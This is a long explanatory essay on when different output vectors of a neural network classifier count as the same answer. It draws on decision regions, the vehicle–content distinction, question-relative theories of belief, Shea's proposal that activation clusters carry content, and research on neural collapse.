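# When different output vectors of a classifier network count as the same answer

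## What does a classifier network output, and why is it unclear when two outputs are the same answer?

A classifier network is a neural network that sorts its inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into cats, dogs and cars, or emails into spam and everything else. For each input, the network computes a list of numbers, one per class, and a separate rule turns that list into the label that people usually call the output. Infinitely many lists lead to the label "cat", and it is unclear whether they all count as the same answer or include different answers that share a label.

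Philosophers call this a question of individuation, that is, of when two things count as one and the same, or as two of the same type. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) cites philosophical work on this question about neural networks dating back to 1993, long before the current effort to explain trained networks by finding the mechanisms inside them.

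### From a photograph to a label

The smallest part of a network is a unit, a much simplified model of a nerve cell that holds a single number, its activation level. Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data (for a photograph, the brightness of each pixel), the output layer holds the result, and the layers in between are called hidden layers. Each connection from a unit to a unit in the next layer has a weight, a positive or negative number that determines how strongly the sending unit raises or lowers the receiving unit's activation level. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, the usual rule is to multiply the sender's activation level by the weight, so a unit at level 1 with a connection of weight 0.02 contributes 0.02.

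The receiving unit adds up its contributions and applies an activation function to the total. In the encyclopedia's simplest example, the function is a threshold at 0.65, so a total of 0.7 switches the unit to 1 and a total of 0.2 leaves it at 0. Most networks today use a less abrupt function. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard choice as the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

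During training, an algorithm runs labelled examples through the network, compares each output with the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The weights are fixed once training ends. In a network where activity flows only forwards, the same input then always produces the same numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* notes.

An activation vector lists the activation levels of all the units in one layer for one input. A layer of three units gives three numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with three axes. A layer's state space is the space of all its possible activation vectors, and it has one dimension per unit. Real state spaces have many more than three dimensions. In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023), Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues examined an image model with 768 dimensions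 in each of its twelve layers.

The classic example of why to look at whole vectors rather than single units is NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to read English text aloud. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, vowels and consonants each had a characteristic pattern across all of NETtalk's hidden units, and neither had a unit of its own. In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (2021), the philosopher Nicholas Shea similarly locates the representations that explain a modern network's performance in distributed patterns in the state space of each layer.

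At the end of the network each class has its own set of weights, and its score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer plus a constant. Suppose two hidden units are active at levels 2 and 1, their weights for "cat" are 1.5 and 1, and the constant is zero. Then the score for "cat" is 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 4. These raw scores are the logits. A logit can be negative, and the logits for one photograph need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that sum to one:

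p_i = exp(q_i) / [exp(q_1) + exp(q_2) + … + exp(q_n)]

Here q_i is the logit of class i, n is the number of classes, and p_i is the softmax value of class i. For logits of 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 58.32. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, which add up to 1 before rounding. Engineers read these values as the probabilities that the input belongs to each class, but one has to check on fresh data whether a network that outputs 0.94 is right 94 per cent of the time.

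The *Softmax Regression* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning points out that softmax preserves ranking, so the class with the highest logit always has the highest softmax value. It also points out that softmax values depend only on the differences between logits. For example, adding 1 to every logit in (4, 1, 0) gives (5, 2, 1), which has exactly the same softmax values. Whether two outputs are identical can therefore depend on whether one compares them before or after softmax.

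The readout is the rule or later process that turns an output vector into a label or an action. The most common readout picks the class with the highest score. Softmax preserves ranking, so this rule picks the same class from the logits as from the softmax values.

### Decision regions

A readout assigns a label to every point in a state space, including the many points that no photograph produces. Fawzi and colleagues, in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), describe this as a partition, a division of a set into cells that do not overlap and together cover the whole set. Each cell, called a decision region, contains all the points with one label. The border between two regions lies where their classes have equal scores, so a convention is needed to break ties there. Fawzi and colleagues partition the input space, but one can partition the space of any layer in the same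 way. In a hidden layer, the decision region for "cat" is the set of activation vectors that the rest of the network and the readout turn into the label "cat".

In the logit layer, each label's region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For example, the region for "cat" contains every vector whose cat logit is higher than its dog and car logits. At any point on the line between two such vectors, each logit is a weighted average of the logits at the two ends, so the cat logit is still the highest. Tětková and colleagues give a general proof for the last layer. Regions in earlier layers may not be convex, because hidden layers can bend a region or break it into separate pieces, so two vectors with the same label may have vectors with a different label between them.

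None of this depends on whether the label is right. The decision region for "cat" contains all the inputs that the model labels "cat", which may include photographs of dogs. Tětková and colleagues therefore distinguish the model's labels from the true classes in the data.

### Three vectors

Take a network with three classes, cat, dog and car, and three photographs that produce the following outputs.

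| Vector | Logits (cat, dog, car) | Softmax values | Label by highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1, 0) | (0.94, 0.05, 0.02) | cat |
| B | (2, 1.8, 0) | (0.51, 0.42, 0.07) | cat |
| C | (1.8, 2, 0) | (0.42, 0.51, 0.07) | dog |

A could be the output for a sharp photograph of a tabby, and B and C the outputs for two nearly identical photographs of something furry in bad light.

The ordinary distance between two vectors is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. In softmax values, A and B lie about 0.57 apart but get the same label, while B and C lie about 0.13 apart and get different labels. The pattern is the same in logits, where A and B lie about 2.15 apart and B and C about 0.28.

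The distance between two output vectors therefore doesn't determine whether they have the same label. Counting two vectors as the same answer whenever their distance is below some cutoff doesn't solve the problem, because any cutoff large enough to group A with B also groups B with C, which has a different label. The problem isn't specific to these numbers. Wherever two regions meet, vectors on opposite sides of the border can be arbitrarily close, while logit vectors inside the "cat" region can be arbitrarily far apart. For example, multiplying B by ten changes the logits to (20, 18, 0) and the softmax values from (0.51, 0.42, 0.07) to (0.88, 0.12, 0.00), but the label is still "cat".

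The gap between A and B is a within-region difference, meaning that both vectors lie in the same decision region. One way to measure it is to compare their distances from the nearest border. In the logit layer, B is only about 0.14 from the border with "dog", while A is about 2.12 away, some fifteen times as far. The highest-score readout discards this information and gives both vectors the same label.

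Other readouts can group the same output vectors differently. Dive into Deep Learning recommends that a classifier output a probability for every class even when the user needs only a single label, so that later decisions can weigh confidence against how serious a mistake would be. For example, a warning system might sound an alarm whenever the softmax value for "car" is above 0.05. B and C, at 0.07, would both set it off, while A, at 0.02, would not. This readout therefore puts B in the same region as C, and A in a different one.

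### Vehicle and content, state and type

So far, "answer" has meant both a list of numbers and a verdict about a photograph. Philosophers of mind distinguish the two as vehicle and content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing. The content is what the vehicle represents, the condition in the world that makes the representation correct or incorrect. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the land is the content. Here the vector is the vehicle, and its content is, roughly, that the photograph shows a cat. If the photograph that produced B shows a small dog, the content is false, though the vector itself, a list of three numbers, is neither true nor false. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, lists allowing for this kind of error among the widely agreed requirements on any theory of representation.

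A representation's content is easy to confuse with its vehicle. Iwan Williams's essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects passages in which researchers use "feature" for a cat's eyes and whiskers and then, in the same paper, for the part of the network that detects them. The difference matters for counting because one content can have several vehicles. Drayson's *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* gives the example of Lois Lane, who has one concept of Superman and another of Clark Kent. Both refer to the same man, but they lead her to behave differently, so an explanation of her behaviour has to count two vehicles. Similarly, A and B might have the same content but be different vehicles.

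A single state also differs from a type of state. If we run the network on the same photograph on Monday and again on Tuesday, two separate events take place in the hardware, but they share one activation vector, much as "cat" written twice on a page is the same word both times. A and B are plainly different events, so asking whether they are the same answer means asking whether the two states belong to one type, and vehicles, in the sense that matters for explanation, are types.

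According to Drayson, physically different states can realise the same vehicle, and so belong to one type, if they share the properties that the processing mechanism responds to, regardless of meaning. Martínez reports that researchers usually individuate vehicles in much the same way, by their effects on later processing. This criterion doesn't settle whether A and B belong to one type until the later processing is specified, because the highest-score readout treats them alike and the car alarm does not. It also doesn't determine how large a type should be. Candidates include single vectors, whole decision regions, and clusters, which are groups of vectors that actual inputs produce and that lie close together and apart from the rest.

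Mace raises this difficulty for brains in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*. Several recent theories hold that content depends partly on the theorist's purposes but that vehicles are real. The evidence that vehicles are real is that scientists keep finding the same pattern of neural activity in different systems. This evidence presupposes some measure of when two patterns are the same, and Mace finds it entirely unclear which measure to use.

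### Three simple positions

The strictest position is that two outputs are the same answer only if their vectors are identical. A, B and C are then three different answers, and almost any two photographs also get different answers, since they rarely produce exactly the same numbers. This position must also specify which layer's vectors to compare, because different logits, such as (4, 1, 0) and (5, 2, 1), can give the same softmax values.

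A second position is that two output vectors are the same answer exactly when they lie in the same decision region. A and B are then the same answer and C is a different one, however close C lies to B. This fits how people ordinarily talk about classifiers ("it said cat both times"), but it also means that whether two vectors are the same answer depends on the readout.

Alternatively, sameness may be a matter of degree, so that A and B are alike to some extent rather than simply the same or different. Measured by distance between softmax values, B is more like C than like A. Another measure could rank the pairs differently, and one that compares only labels would group A and B together again. This view also leaves open whether the drop from 0.94 to 0.51 is part of the answer, as a level of confidence would be.

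A theory of representation requires a choice between these positions because it assigns contents to types of vehicle. Without a rule for whether A and B are one vehicle or two, the theory doesn't specify what has the content "cat". A theory of explanation also requires a choice, because any explanation of why the network answered "cat" applies to a range of vectors. The choice determines which differences among those vectors the explanation can leave out.

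## Does the question being asked decide what counts as the same answer?

If two outputs are the same answer whenever they lie in the same decision region, then sameness depends on the readout. People choose a readout based on what they want to know. One person may want to know which of three classes a photograph belongs to, while another only wants to know whether it shows an animal. So perhaps the question decides which vectors are the same answer. Philosophers and linguists have a theory of questions precise enough to test this idea.

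### Questions as partitions

The theory starts from logical space, the set of all possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things could be. A question divides this set into cells. Yalcin (2008), in *Modality and Inquiry*, traces the idea to a 1958 paper by Charles Hamblin.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, Hamblin's 1973 theory treats a question like "Who is coming for dinner?" as the set of its possible answers, such as "Paul is coming", but gives no clear test for which replies belong in the set. In 1984 Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof instead used the true exhaustive answer, which settles whether each candidate is coming. Worlds with the same exhaustive answer form one cell in a partition of logical space. If only Paul and Nina might come, there are four cells: neither comes, only Paul comes, only Nina comes, or both come. A complete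 answer picks one cell, while a partial answer, such as "at least one of them is coming", rules out some cells but leaves several.

David Lewis gave a related account of subject matters in 1988. Two possible worlds share a cell of the subject matter "the seventeenth century" if their seventeenth centuries are exactly alike, however much else differs. A statement is entirely about a subject matter if its truth value never changes within a cell. This account suits classifiers, which aren't given questions, because it doesn't require anyone to ask one.

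Some questions draw more distinctions than others. Hoek, in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, defines the relation as follows. Write w ~Q v when worlds w and v share a cell of question Q. Then R is part of Q, or at least as coarse as Q, if and only if

w ~R v whenever w ~Q v.

Equivalently, every cell of R is a union of cells of Q. "What month is it?" is coarser than "What date is it?", because worlds that agree on the date also agree on the month. A complete answer to the finer question therefore also answers the coarser one. For many pairs of questions, neither is coarser than the other. For example, knowing the month doesn't tell you the day of the week, or vice versa.

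### Matching regions to cells

A question divides the ways the world could be into cells, one for each possible answer. A readout divides a state space into decision regions, and a key assigns each region to one of the question's cells. For "cat, dog or car?", the key assigns the "cat" region to the worlds in which the photograph shows a cat. Two vectors give the same answer to the question when the key assigns their regions to the same cell.

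The correspondence is exact if every region maps to one cell and every cell has one region mapped to it, whether or not the network is accurate. A network that labels every dog "cat" may still have three regions for three cells, and it then answers the question being asked, though incorrectly for dogs.

A difference between the number of regions and the number of cells may be harmless. For example, a network may have separate labels for tabbies and Siamese cats when its user only wants to know whether the animal is a cat. The regions for those two labels then share a cell, so vectors on either side of the border between them count as the same answer for that user.

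A cell without a region is a worse problem, because no output vector can give that answer. The question "Which of the three appear in the photograph?" has eight cells, because cat, dog and car may each be present or absent. The highest-score readout has only three regions, so at least five cells have none. One of these is "dog and car, but no cat", which is the correct answer for a photograph of a dog sitting in a car.

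The question "Cat, dog or car?" needs no extra cells because it presupposes that the photograph shows exactly one of the three. Someone who sees a teapot can reject the presupposition and reply "none of these", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a corrective answer. The highest-score readout has no region for that reply, and the softmax values sum to one whatever is in the picture. One can add a "none" cell and train the network to use it. But the encyclopedia points out that the theory itself still has a weakness, because a simple partition treats "neither" and "both" the same as the answers the speaker offered, although they plainly have a different status.

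### One vector, two answers

Suppose every photograph shows exactly one cat, dog or car. "Is it an animal?" is then coarser than "which class?", since its "yes" cell is the union of the cat and dog cells. If the reader works out the second answer from the label, the "yes" region in state space is likewise the union of the cat and dog regions. The "yes" region may differ from that union if the reader instead adds the softmax values for cat and dog and says "yes" when the total is above 0.5.

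| Softmax values (cat, dog, car) | Class by highest score | Cat + dog | Animal, by the sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | car | 0.6 | yes |
| (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) | car | 0.1 | no |
| (0.45, 0.15, 0.4) | cat | 0.6 | yes |

The vector in the top row gives conflicting answers, since a car is not an animal. The top two rows also give the same answer to the finer question but different answers to the coarser one, and no two worlds could differ in that way.

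This happens because the cat and dog values sum to more than 0.5 exactly when the car value is below 0.5. If cat or dog has the highest value, the car value must be below 0.5, so the "yes" region contains all of the cat and dog regions. It also contains a slice of the car region, because car can have the highest value while staying below 0.5, as it does at 0.4. That slice is a quarter of the car region by area, or a twelfth of all possible softmax outputs for three classes, though a trained network may rarely produce vectors there. With more classes, the conflict can be more extreme. If ten breeds of dog have 0.09 each and car has 0.1, the highest-score readout gives "car" while the sum for "animal" is 0.9.

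The softmax values themselves are consistent, since a photograph can have a 0.4 chance of showing a car and a 0.6 chance of showing an animal. The conflict arises when each question gets a single definite answer. Suppose the values match real frequencies. Among photographs with the output (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) for cat, dog and car, the label "car" is wrong 60 per cent of the time and "cat" and "dog" are each wrong 70 per cent of the time, so "car" is the best label. "Yes, an animal" is wrong 40 per cent of the time and "no" 60 per cent, so "yes" is the best reply. Minimising errors on each question separately therefore produces conflicting answers. Deriving "not an animal" from "car" restores consistency but raises the error rate on the second question from 40 to 60 per cent.

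People's judgements show the same pattern. Mandelkern's seminar handout *Mind & Language* (2026) describes a lottery with 1,000 tickets, in which Susie holds 450 and 550 other people hold one each. It seems right to answer "no" to "Will Susie win?" but "Susie" to "Who will win?" If Billie holds all 550 remaining tickets instead, the natural answer to the second question is "Billie". Mandelkern takes such cases to suggest that one can rationally believe something relative to one question and its negation relative to another, but leaves open whether people are just making a mistake about probabilities.

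The handout also discusses Ben Holguín's constraint that a belief may not leave out a possibility while including a less probable one. If A, B and C have chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.15, one may believe "A" or "A or B", but believing "B or C" would be bizarre. If a classifier outputs (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) for cat, dog and car, the constraint forbids answering "cat or dog" to "which class?", because that leaves out car, which is more probable. But "animal" covers the same possibilities as "cat or dog", and is the natural answer to "is it an animal?".

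Which vectors count as the same answer depends on both the question, which sets the possible answers, and the readout, which assigns each vector to one of them. Two readouts for the same question can disagree. For "is it an animal?", adding the values puts the top two rows of the table in different regions, while deriving the reply from the label puts them in the same one.

### Belief relative to a question

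Several philosophers hold that human belief also depends on a question. They are responding to an older view that treats a belief state as a set of possible worlds, those compatible with everything the person believes. On that view, a person believes whatever is true in all of these worlds, and so believes every logical consequence of their beliefs. Real people don't believe all of these consequences. In Hoek's example, Joe believes that a box holds thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs but hasn't done the multiplication, so he doesn't believe that it holds 156 eggs.

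Yalcin replaces the single worlds with the cells of a partition, which he calls a resolution. A proposition is visible at a resolution if every cell either implies it or contradicts it, much as in Lewis's test for what a statement is about. People have accessible beliefs only in visible propositions, and whatever else follows from these is implicit. Finer partitions take more memory to store. Identifying one cell in a partition of 81 takes about 6.34 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 81. On this account, reasoning consists partly in moving to a finer partition at which more consequences become visible, and people with limited resources can't always do that.

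Hoek (2022), in *Questions in Action*, adds that a belief guides action only when the person faces the question it answers. In Hoek's example, Juliet finds a note with a smudged phone number ending in 6300, recognises it as Romeo's and hurries to his house. Nobody answers the door, so she goes to a phone booth to call him, but she can't remember the last four digits. Hoek says she has an answer to "whose number ends in 6300?" but none to "what are the last four digits of Romeo's number?", although the two answers would be true in exactly the same worlds.

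In Hoek's definition, a choice raises a question if each option has a constant payoff within each cell, so which questions it raises depends on what is at stake. Suppose a wildlife camera must keep or delete each photograph. Keeping an animal is worth 1, keeping a car is worth −1 because it wastes storage, and deleting is worth 0. The payoffs are the same for cats and dogs, so the choice raises "is it an animal?". But they are also constant within each cell of "which class?", so the choice raises that question too. If the output is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) for cat, dog and car, acting on "car" means deleting the photograph, while acting on "animal" means keeping it. If the softmax values match real frequencies, keeping is better on average, since its expected payoff is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2.

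Hoek's principle of Harmonic Parts rules out such conflicts in a rational person. It requires anyone with beliefs about a question to have matching beliefs about each of its parts, so a person who believes that it is the 13th of March must also believe that it is March. A network that used both readouts would violate this principle. Yalcin's framework has no such requirement and can represent the two answers as separate states for separate questions. The lottery is a difficult case for Harmonic Parts, because "will Susie win?" is part of "who will win?" but the natural answers to the two questions conflict.

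Even Yalcin's more permissive account may attribute too many beliefs. Someone who has settled four independent yes-or-no questions has picked one of 16 cells. Every union of cells that includes that cell is an accessible belief. Each of the other 15 cells can be in or out of the union, which makes 2^15, or 32,768, beliefs. Yalcin raises this objection himself and suggests that realistic partitions may have only half a dozen cells or fewer.

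Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *Idle Questions* (2024), press a similar point against Hoek. Chip reads the security code 107 on his bank card. "Is the code prime?" is part of "what is the code?", because any particular number settles whether it is prime. By Hoek's rules, Chip can't believe that the code is 107 without also believing that it is prime, which seems much too demanding. The rules also cause trouble in Juliet's case. Suppose that in the phone booth she knows how the number starts, as a partial answer to "what is Romeo's number?", and still believes that it ends in 6300, as an answer to "does it end in 6300?". The rules combine the two beliefs, which implies that she should be able to dial. Kipper and colleagues add that panic or loud music could also stop her from recalling the digits. They propose that belief depends on circumstances in general, of which the question is only one.

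The objection about prime numbers matters little for a three-class network, because the question it is used to answer has few parts. The point about circumstances applies well, because the same vector and question can produce "yes" or "no" depending on which readout is attached.

### Questions the network was not trained on

Suppose a network trained only on the labels "cat", "dog" and "car" outputs (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The question "is it an animal?" is visible by Yalcin's test, since each of the three classes implies a yes or a no. The highest-score readout gives "car", which implies "not an animal", so the network's answer is no. But a reader who adds the softmax values for "cat" and "dog" gets 0.6 and will say the answer is yes, using numbers that the highest-score readout discards.

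Other questions correspond to no region of the network's own readout. An example is "Does the photograph show an outdoor scene?", since cats, dogs and cars can each appear indoors or outdoors. A reader could still answer it from the vectors in a hidden layer if outdoor scenes happen to produce distinctive vectors there.

A network shouldn't be credited with answering every question that a reader could settle from its vectors. Anyone with good eyesight can tell from the pixels of a sharp photograph whether it shows an animal, so the input layer would already have answered that question before the network computed anything. One could count only questions that a simple readout settles, such as adding two numbers, but simplicity comes in degrees. In a passage that Yalcin quotes, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker finds "no very natural place to draw the line" between easily accessible information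 and the rest.

Hoek's link to action gives a firmer criterion, if we are willing to extend it from people to machines. If the wildlife camera adds the two values and uses the sum to decide whether to keep or delete the photograph, the network and the camera together answer "is it an animal?". If nothing uses the sum, the network only supplies numbers from which somebody else could answer. Stalnaker doubted that a question-based model could cover agents in general, because he wanted an account of belief "not just for expert systems and people who staff information booths", as Hoek quotes him. This doubt matters less here because a classifier is much more like an information booth than like Juliet.

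An uncomfortable consequence of the criterion is that connecting the camera changes which vectors count as the same answer, even though the network's weights and vectors stay the same, because it changes which questions the network helps to answer. Anyone who thinks sameness must depend on the network alone will have to find it in the vectors themselves, for instance in how they cluster.

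## Are clusters of activation the things that carry content?

Training often leaves a layer's activation vectors in clusters. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, proposed that these clusters are the vehicles of content in the hidden layers of a connectionist system (an older name for a neural network). If so, two vectors from one cluster can be the same vehicle whatever question a user later asks. Shea had developed the proposal at greater length in a doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), as an alternative to the idea that each hidden unit has its own content.

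### One unit, one content

To find the content of a single unit, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most and look for a property they share. On this approach, a whole activation vector represents a mixture of these small contents, or microfeatures, each in proportion to its unit's activation level. If a unit responds strongly to pointed ears, steering wheels and wire fences, its microfeature would be "a pointed ear, a steering wheel or a wire fence", and every vector in which the unit is active would include some of that content.

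Shea objects that the contents are often long, strange lists like this one. They are also unstable, because adding or removing one unit changes the content of every vector in the layer. They rarely match between networks. Two networks with the same design and training examples usually end up with quite different weights, because training starts from random weights and the order of the examples varies. A unit in one network therefore seldom has a counterpart in the other. Finally, the method would give contents even to the units of an untrained network with random weights, since each unit responds more to some inputs than to others. Shea takes this to refute the method, because there is no reason to think that such a network represents anything.

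### Four requirements

Shea starts with the vehicles and asks how to sort a network's states into types without mentioning what they mean. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, quotes the four requirements from the 2007 paper. In paraphrase, a way of typing vehicles should:

1. capture an underlying property of the mechanism by which the network performs its task;
2. abstract away from individual weights and particular activation vectors;
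3. be something that different networks trained on the same task can share;
4. help to explain how the network gets inputs right that it never received in training.

Counting two vectors as the same only when they are identical fails this test, because it can't explain why the network handles a new photograph like an old one. Input-output behaviour alone doesn't meet the first requirement, because many internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

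### How to find the clusters

The procedure needs a network that classifies most of its training examples correctly. With the weights fixed, one runs every example through the network again and records the hidden layer's activation vector. One then keeps only the vectors from examples the network gets right, measures the distance between every pair, and groups vectors that are close to each other and far from the rest. Whether vectors count as close depends on the spread of that layer's vectors, not on an absolute cutoff. Shea accepts that clusters can be counted by various methods and that a cluster's edge may be vague.

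Using clusters partly avoids the problem with vectors A, B and C, where any cutoff large enough to group A with B also grouped B with C. If clear photographs of cats form one cluster and clear photographs of dogs another, vectors like B and C may lie between the clusters and belong to neither. But then we can't use the clusters to decide whether B is the same answer as A.

Distance matters because each unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the vector's values. If two vectors differ by 0.1 in one unit, and the weight from that unit is 1.5, the sums differ by only 0.15. The weights may also bring distant vectors together, but Shea argues that closeness is the only guarantee of similar treatment built into the architecture, whatever the weights are. This guarantee is weak because a large weight can magnify a small difference. With a weight of 150, the same difference of 0.1 would change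 the sum by 15.

Shea suggests a helpful refinement called processing topography analysis. It measures how much the next layer's response changes after a small shift from each of many points across the state space. Lines drawn where the response changes sharply divide the space into areas. One then merges clusters that share an area and splits clusters that straddle a line. Shea says the final division should also give the clusters simple contents. This is a real drawback, since the plan was to sort vehicles into types without appealing to content, but Shea holds that theories of vehicles and content have to develop in parallel.

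NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud, shows what the method can find. Its makers paired each hidden vector with its nearest neighbour, joined the pairs to their nearest pairs, and continued until they had a tree. The tree divided broadly into vowels and consonants, with finer branches for types of sound. They had trained the network to produce individual phonemes, or speech sounds, not to sort them into vowels and consonants. However, most of its output units stand for features of articulation, and each phoneme is a pattern across several of them. Vowels share some of these features, which may have encouraged the division. The tree isn't conclusive evidence of clusters, because this method builds a tree from any set of points, whether or not there are gaps between groups.

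### Is a cluster one vehicle or many?

Shea offers a modest and a radical version of the proposal. The versions differ on whether two vectors in the same cluster are the same vehicle.

On the modest version, the basic vehicles are the vectors at the centres of the clusters, and all other vectors get their contents as combinations of these. For example, a hidden layer with two units might have a cat cluster centred on (8, 1) and a dog cluster centred on (1, 8). The vector (6, 3) is about 0.71 times the cat centre plus 0.29 times the dog centre, so it gets its content from both. Every distinct vector is still a distinct vehicle, so (8.2, 0.9) and (7.9, 1.1) are two vehicles with nearly the same content. A larger layer may have a 512-dimensional state space, but combinations of ten centres cover at most ten dimensions of it, and any part of a vector outside those ten gets no content.

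The radical version treats all the vectors in a cluster as one type, regardless of their positions within it. It describes the network as turning inputs into clusters and clusters into outputs, without mentioning activation levels. Shea compares this to a digital computer, in which any voltage between 0 and, say, 1.4 volts counts as a 0 and any higher voltage counts as a 1. A programmer doesn't need to know whether a wire was at 0.3 or 0.9 volts. On this version, (8.2, 0.9) and (7.9, 1.1) are the same vehicle, and (6, 3) is a vehicle only if it falls inside a cluster.

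Shea concedes that the analogy is inexact. Engineers design a computer so that no later step depends on whether a voltage is 0.3 or 0.9, but nobody designs a hidden layer that way, and later layers may respond to a vector's position within its cluster. Where they do, the radical version loses relevant information, so Shea allows several levels of description, with finer types below the coarse ones.

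In 1990, Jeffrey Elman trained a network to predict the next word in a text, and its clusters had levels of this kind. Its hidden layer separated nouns from verbs, then animate nouns from inanimate ones, and then words for humans from words for animals. The vectors for "woman" and "dog" would be one vehicle at the level of animate nouns and two at the level below. Whether two vectors are the same vehicle therefore depends on the level, and the clusters don't determine which level to use. The answer still depends partly on the user's question, a dependence that clusters seemed to remove.

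### From new inputs to content

A cluster might be a useful summary of a network's activity without representing anything. Shea's case for content rests on generalisation, a network's ability to classify inputs from outside its training set. A new input is encoded differently from every training example, but it often produces a hidden vector inside an existing cluster. The network then processes it as it processed the old examples in that cluster, which explains why it gets the same output but not why that output is correct. According to Shea, the best explanation is that the new input shares some task-relevant property with the old examples, and that the network uses the cluster to track this property.

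The argument applies only to networks that meet four conditions. The network must correctly classify some inputs whose encodings differ from those in the training set. These inputs must fall into the same hidden clusters as training examples, and they must do so because they share a property with those examples. The property must also be relevant to the task. Shea treats the number of networks that meet all four conditions as an empirical question.

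Shea retells an unpublished case in which researchers trained a network to distinguish photographs with camouflaged tanks from photographs without them. The network failed badly on a new batch. In the original batch, all the tank photographs were taken in the morning and all the others in the afternoon, and the network had become sensitive to the difference in light, which was irrelevant to the task.

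Under Shea's rule for assigning content, a cluster represents that the current input has a certain property. The inputs that produce vectors in the cluster must share this property, and it must distinguish them from inputs that produce vectors in the layer's other clusters. It must also be causally or constitutively relevant to the properties that the outputs represent. Shea counts only natural properties, to exclude arbitrary disjunctions. The content of NETtalk's vowel cluster is then roughly "this is a vowel". Being a vowel is constitutively relevant because it is part of what it is to be, for example, the "ee" sound in "see". The outputs get their contents from the people who trained the network, so the contents of hidden clusters are derivative.

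The rule also allows a cluster to misrepresent. Suppose NETtalk reads the word "yacht" and the vector for the "y" lands in the vowel cluster. The hidden layer then represents a consonant as a vowel, and the output will usually be wrong too, but the later weights might still produce the right phoneme by luck. If the "y" lands among the consonants but the output is a "w" sound, the hidden layer is right and the output is wrong. The final label doesn't show whether the hidden layer was right, so hidden clusters help explain how the network went wrong.

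Townsend, who credits the point to Jon Opie, objects that networks transform particular vectors and never whole clusters, so it is unclear how a cluster's content could cause anything. One solution is to assign the content to each vector in the cluster instead. In the thesis, Shea replies that the same puzzle arises for any higher-level description, including describing people by their beliefs. Whether the content belongs to the cluster or to each vector makes little difference to whether two vectors count as the same answer, because all the vectors in a cluster have the same content either way.

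### Does training produce clusters?

The diagram in Shea's 2007 paper, which Townsend calls idealised, shows two well-separated groups of points in a layer of two units. When Townsend trained networks to sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, the points gathered at the corners and edges of the state space, and neighbouring groups weren't always clearly separated. But these networks had only two or three hidden units, which is very few for five colours.

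Much larger networks can be far tidier, as Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found. They trained 480 image classifiers of three designs on seven datasets, and continued long after the networks had practically stopped making errors on the training images. In this last phase, the vectors of the final hidden layer settled into a very regular arrangement, which they called neural collapse. It has four parts:

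- **NC1:** The vectors of each class shrink towards their average, the class mean.
- **NC2:** The class means, measured from the average of all vectors, become equally long and as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1), which gives 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten.
- **NC3:** Each class's weights in the output layer line up with its class mean.
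- **NC4:** The network gives each vector the label of the nearest class mean.

Shea's premise needs only NC1. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) gives a simple measure of it:

NC1 = Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_B)

Here Tr(Σ_W) is the average squared distance of the vectors from their own class means, and Tr(Σ_B) is the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. At a value of 0.01, a typical vector is a tenth as far from its class mean as that mean is from the overall mean. At full collapse, each class is a single tight cluster, and each decision region consists of the points nearest to one cluster. Sorting the training vectors by cluster then gives the same groups as sorting them by label.

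How close a network comes to this depends on how it is trained. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (Rupa, 2026) used the same measure on fairly small networks and three standard image datasets. When Rupa trained with cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classifiers, NC1 stalled above 0.076 for 600 passes through the data, even though the network had classified every training image correctly since the tenth. NC1 fell below 0.01 only when Rupa trained with squared error instead. Too little or too much weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, also prevented collapse. With some activation functions, NC1 levelled off between 0.03 and 0.08.

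These cases fail Rupa's standard for collapse, but the vectors may still form clusters in Shea's sense. At 0.076, the distance from a typical vector to its class mean is only a little over a quarter of the distance from that mean to the overall mean.

*Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between full collapse and mere clustering. Across about 3,900 training runs, networks often collapsed under the training algorithms SGD and Adam but not under AdamW, a close relative of Adam that applies weight decay differently. The table gives the results for one network trained on pictures of clothing. The second and third columns concern the spread within classes relative to the spread between them (NC1), and the last concerns how far the class means are from the ideal arrangement (NC2).

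| Training algorithm | Within-class spread at the end | Fall in spread since the start | Fall in deviation from the ideal arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.05 | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Adam | 0.04 | 99.5% | 63.9% |
| AdamW | 0.20 | 97.2% | 32.4% |

Even under AdamW, the vectors of each class drew together almost as much as under the other two algorithms. The percentages imply that the index of spread started at about 7 or 8, so the vectors of each class were not tightly clustered before training. This fits Shea's view that an untrained network has no vehicles yet.

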